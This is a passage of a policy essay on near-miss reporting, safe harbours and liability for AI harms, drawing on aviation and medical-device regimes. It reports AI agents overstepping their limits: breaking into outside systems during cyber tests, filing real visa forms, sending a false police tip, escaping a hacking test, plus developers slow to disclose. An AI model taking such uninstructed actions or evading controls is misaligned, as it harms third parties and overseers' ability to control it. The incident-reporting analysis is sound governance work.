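Under the directive, a near miss can still cost the manufacturer money later if it leads to a recall or another safety intervention by a regulator or the manufacturer. Judges must take any relevant intervention into account when they decide whether a product is defective. The recitals state that an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defect, so the claimant still has to persuade the court that the product was defective.

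Suppose a regulator discovers the chatbot's lethal dosage answers before anyone has died and orders the developer to correct them. The developer installs a filter that stops only half. A user later dies after following one of the rest, and a court would award his family $1 million if they proved a defect. If the order raises their chance of proving it from 50 to 80 per cent, it adds $300,000 to what the developer can expect to pay for each death. With one death for every 50,000 answers, that is

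$300,000 ÷ 50,000 = $6

for each lethal answer the developer fails to stop, compared with an expected harm of $260. The extra cost is small, but it falls only on a developer that leaves part of the fault in place. One that fixes it completely pays nothing.

A near miss can also weaken the developer's defences. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. A developer would struggle to use it for a fault that had already appeared while the model was under its control. The developer also cannot argue that the product was safe when first sold if the defect exists because it failed to supply a necessary safety update.

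A claimant who has made a plausible case may also be able to get the developer's records. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. Nobody could demand Amazon's engineering records in the Alexa case, but under the directive, a child who burned her hand after a similar answer could ask for the records of the earlier answer.

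These rules give developers a reason to avoid formal recalls. A recall counts as evidence of a defect, but under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better version, including an update, comes out later. A developer that finds a dangerous fault would therefore rather release a routine update than announce a recall, much as the manufacturer in *Boston Scientific* would have owed less if it had kept quiet about its pacemakers. The update may fix the fault just as well, but regulators and users would be less likely to learn about the fault.

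## Reporting without punishment: aviation, medical devices and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures

A company can report only the near misses it finds, and finding them takes work. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth case in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, but found nothing else as serious.

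If each case had brought a fine, a more effective search would have cost Anthropic more. The main argument against fining near misses is that a company that expects to pay for whatever it finds has less reason to look, or to tell anyone. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) similarly argues that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and calls for the state to make reporting cheaper.

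The information can also be worth far more than the fine. Claude submitted 21 false forms to American authorities in 2026. If each carried an expected harm of $500 (a figure invented for illustration), the right charge would total $10,500. A large developer would barely notice that sum, but every company that lets AI agents fill in web forms could learn from the mistake.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

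On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which knows about aviation but has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

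A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic fills in a form describing what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the people involved, return the date-stamped strip to the reporter, and add many of the reports to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

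The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation another way, for example from a controller who saw a plane at the wrong altitude, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot can prove, with the stamped strip, that they reported to NASA within ten days of the event, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

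The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct showing that the pilot is not competent to fly. Pilots can report as many mistakes as they like, but the waiver is unavailable to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

### Did it make flying safer?

NASA has received more than two million reports, and in recent years about 100,000 a year. The best evidence that protection from punishment encourages reporting comes from Denmark. A 2001 law there protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, and it kept the reports confidential. Reports rose from 15 a year to 980 in the law's first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

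It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. NASA's alerts have led airports to change confusing signs and the FAA to correct charts, but nobody can count the accidents that would otherwise have happened. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also introduced better warning systems, simulators and crew training. The database also cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify most of the reports.

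Reports also achieve nothing unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that between October 2021 and December 2024, planes and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Pilots had complained to ASRS about the helicopters. The FAA had plenty of information about the near misses but did not move the helicopter route.

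An AI version would also have trouble concealing which company a report was about, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Removing a name hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone who read that 700 agents had escaped from a hacking test would soon guess whose they were. Confidentiality could protect the engineer who reported the escape, but probably not the developer.

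### Malfunctions that could kill next time

The Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury."

This is a workable definition of a reportable near miss because the duty to report doesn't depend on luck. If a pump starts to give a patient ten times the right dose and a nurse stops it in time, the maker must still report the malfunction, because the next nurse may not stop it in time. Under the agency's guidance, "likely" covers any chance of death or serious injury that is not remote.

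Applying the test to AI takes care. A maker might specify that its software finds 95 per cent of brain bleeds on scans. If it misses 50 of 1,000 scans with bleeds, it is performing as specified, so no single miss is clearly a malfunction. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the misses double to 100, something has gone wrong, but each miss looks like the earlier ones. The maker will not notice the change unless somebody compares the software's results with what later happened to the patients.

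A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a medical device, but a similar rule could cover the lethal answers in the dosage example. One more such answer would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a death, which a developer could fairly call remote. But the fault produces 2,000 such answers a year, so the chance of at least one death is about 4 per cent a year. An AI rule should therefore be based on the risk if the fault continued, rather than the risk if it occurred once more.

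Compulsory reporting produces a lot of information about harmless failures. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022, nearly two-thirds of which concerned malfunctions. About 71 per cent arrived within 30 days of the company learning of the event, and 9 per cent arrived after more than six months.

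Those figures leave out events that nobody reported. In 1986 congressional auditors estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the agency. That estimate predates today's rules, but there still seem to be few reports about AI devices. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports for 823 devices, and more than 98 per cent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The other devices may have been very safe, but it is more likely that doctors seldom recognise a wrong prediction as a malfunction.

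### Visa applications and a false murder tip

No rule like the one for medical devices covers general-purpose AI, so developers decide which near misses to disclose. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on cases in which Claude took unrequested actions on real websites.

In one case, a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that it filed one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems.

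The second case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October.

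The police complained of a delay of about two months. By these dates, the delay was 81 days, and for about ten weeks of it Anthropic did not know about the tip. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September, so it took no more than about two weeks to tell the police. Earlier monitoring could have shortened the delay by months, far more than the days a stricter notification deadline would have saved.

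The harm was small in both cases, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as "minimal". But if the tip had sounded more convincing, detectives might have questioned an innocent person or raised a grieving family's hopes.

No authority appears to have fined Anthropic or taken it to court over either case. Giving false information to the government can be a crime, but the offence generally requires someone to know the information is false, and nobody at Anthropic had told the models to submit it. California's SB 53 probably did not require a report either, since nobody was injured and the models were not deceiving their developer. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour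 that has not caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, but Anthropic had not yet gone public, and 20 unprocessed visa forms were very unlikely to have qualified.

Anthropic did face some consequences. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked, and it began changing how it trains its models. Its representatives also had to meet Philadelphia police officials, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

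These disclosures are reasonable evidence that a developer will sometimes report near misses without being forced to, but they left a lot out. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not reveal how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed, or how often the behaviour occurred. After the earlier break-ins, members of Congress asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar repeats the question because Anthropic's first reply did not address it.

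Other developers have been slower to tell the people affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

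### What Washington has asked for

The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure on the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four senior officials, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The task force called this process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not say how the government would enforce the process or what the penalties would be. A task force's statement does not by itself create a legal duty, and this one cited no statute.

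The task force then began to design a reporting system. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the group held its first official meeting on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

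The next day, the standards agency NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents. It recommends ten practices, including keeping evidence, strengthening containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. Hoefer reports that it also sets up channels for telling the three agencies about near misses.

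The guidance uses "near-miss" in an unusual way. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

| Event | Under the guidance |
|---|---|
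| An agent files a real visa application that nobody processes | Probably a control incident |
| It tries to file one, but a network filter blocks it | Probably a control near-miss |
| A user tricks it into filing one | Neither, because someone instructed it |
| A chatbot tells a user that a lethal dose is safe | Probably neither |

The guidance therefore covers some events that no reporting law does, such as a failed escape attempt. It mostly does not cover bad advice from a chatbot that is under its developer's control, although such advice could kill more people than a stray visa form.

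The government has not separated the people who receive reports from those who threaten punishment. NIST could receive reports, as NASA does in aviation, since it sets standards and does not prosecute anyone. But the task force's leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law. The leaders have warned that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and they expect companies to inform the public immediately. Given that warning, a developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to say as little as possible.

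Congress had not filled the gap by 30 November, according to Fischer and Presta. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions.

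### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief offers the most detailed proposal for fixing these laws, with seven recommendations. The first two would extend reporting to near misses and internal testing, which would cover Anthropic's October cases. Under the third, an independent investigator would examine any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, and could have asked Anthropic the questions that members of Congress had to ask twice.

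GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must keep, and it wants agents to be easier to trace to their developers. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have known from the form that a Claude model had filled it in. Tracing is hardest for open-weight models, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting duties to other companies in the supply chain.

The remaining recommendations are to test safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly, to require developers to plan repairs, and to check that they make those repairs and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The checks matter most, because recording near misses did not by itself change anything at Reagan National.

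### When a safe harbour goes wrong

The usual objection to safe harbours is that they let a company report the same fault repeatedly without being punished. A notorious example comes from American aviation, where a separate FAA programme spares airlines a fine if they report a violation before the FAA learns of it, stop it immediately, and fix it permanently.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 of its planes, which had made almost 60,000 flights without them. It then kept flying the planes for over a week, on 1,451 more flights, and an FAA supervisor knew. When mechanics inspected the planes, they found cracks in six. Nobody was hurt, but after two FAA inspectors complained to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

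The programme's rules were sensible, since they required Southwest to stop the violation at once, but one friendly official could let the airline ignore them. A safe harbour for AI should therefore not depend on a single supervisor's judgement, and the person who grants the protection should not also check the repair.

### Sparing the report and charging for the fault

A legislature could forgive the fault for a limited time and charge for it afterwards. In the dosage example, a developer might have 60 days after its first report to stop the lethal answers, and owe nothing for those it gives in that period. After that it would owe the expected harm of $260 for each further answer it reports. A developer that kept quiet would owe $2,600 for each answer regulators found, from the first day. If they find one in ten, the expected fines over the first year are:

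| What the developer does | Expected fines |
|---|---|
| Reports at once and fixes the fault within 60 days | $0 |
| Keeps quiet but fixes it within 60 days | $86,000 |
| Reports at once but never fixes it | $434,000 |
| Keeps quiet and never fixes it | $520,000 |

If a filter costs $300,000 a year, the first option is the cheapest. Kaplow and Shavell would also charge the reporting developer for the first 60 days, since users are in danger then. Waiving that charge gives up $86,000 in exchange for learning about the fault early.

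After the deadline, reporting an answer costs the same on average as hiding it, so the fine for hiding it should be somewhat higher than $2,600. If fixing a fault costs more than paying for it, regulators would still need the power to order repairs, as in a recall.

Sixty days would be far too long for some faults. For example, a developer whose agents have broken into another company's systems should get protection only if it stops them immediately and keeps them contained until someone has checked the repair. Like the pilots' waiver, the safe harbour should exclude deliberate violations, and it should not affect claims by anyone who was hurt.

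A late-reporting fine like the one under section 15(b) can punish concealment without punishing the fault. It is hard to decide when the deadline should start. If it starts when a company discovers an event, the company can delay it by not looking. ASRS counts from when the pilot knew or should have known, and a similar rule for AI would require a standard for how often developers search their logs. Anthropic told the police within about two weeks of detecting the tip, which might well be prompt enough. It is harder to say whether taking ten weeks to detect it was too long. Deleting or altering logs should carry its own fine, even if nobody can prove what the logs contained.

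Protection from regulators may still not be enough because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could be just as useful to a plaintiff trying to show what the company knew and when. A statute could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but still let them obtain the logs and emails behind it. The FAA's rule similarly keeps the pilot's report out of enforcement, but not what the controller saw.

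The definition of a repeated fault would be the hardest part to write. A developer that releases a new model every few months could describe each recurrence as a new problem, sometimes correctly. For example, Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a software fault and later because of a remote worker's mistake. In serious cases, the independent investigators that GovAI recommends could decide whether the cause was the same, and a developer that had already used its 60 days on that cause would not get another 60.
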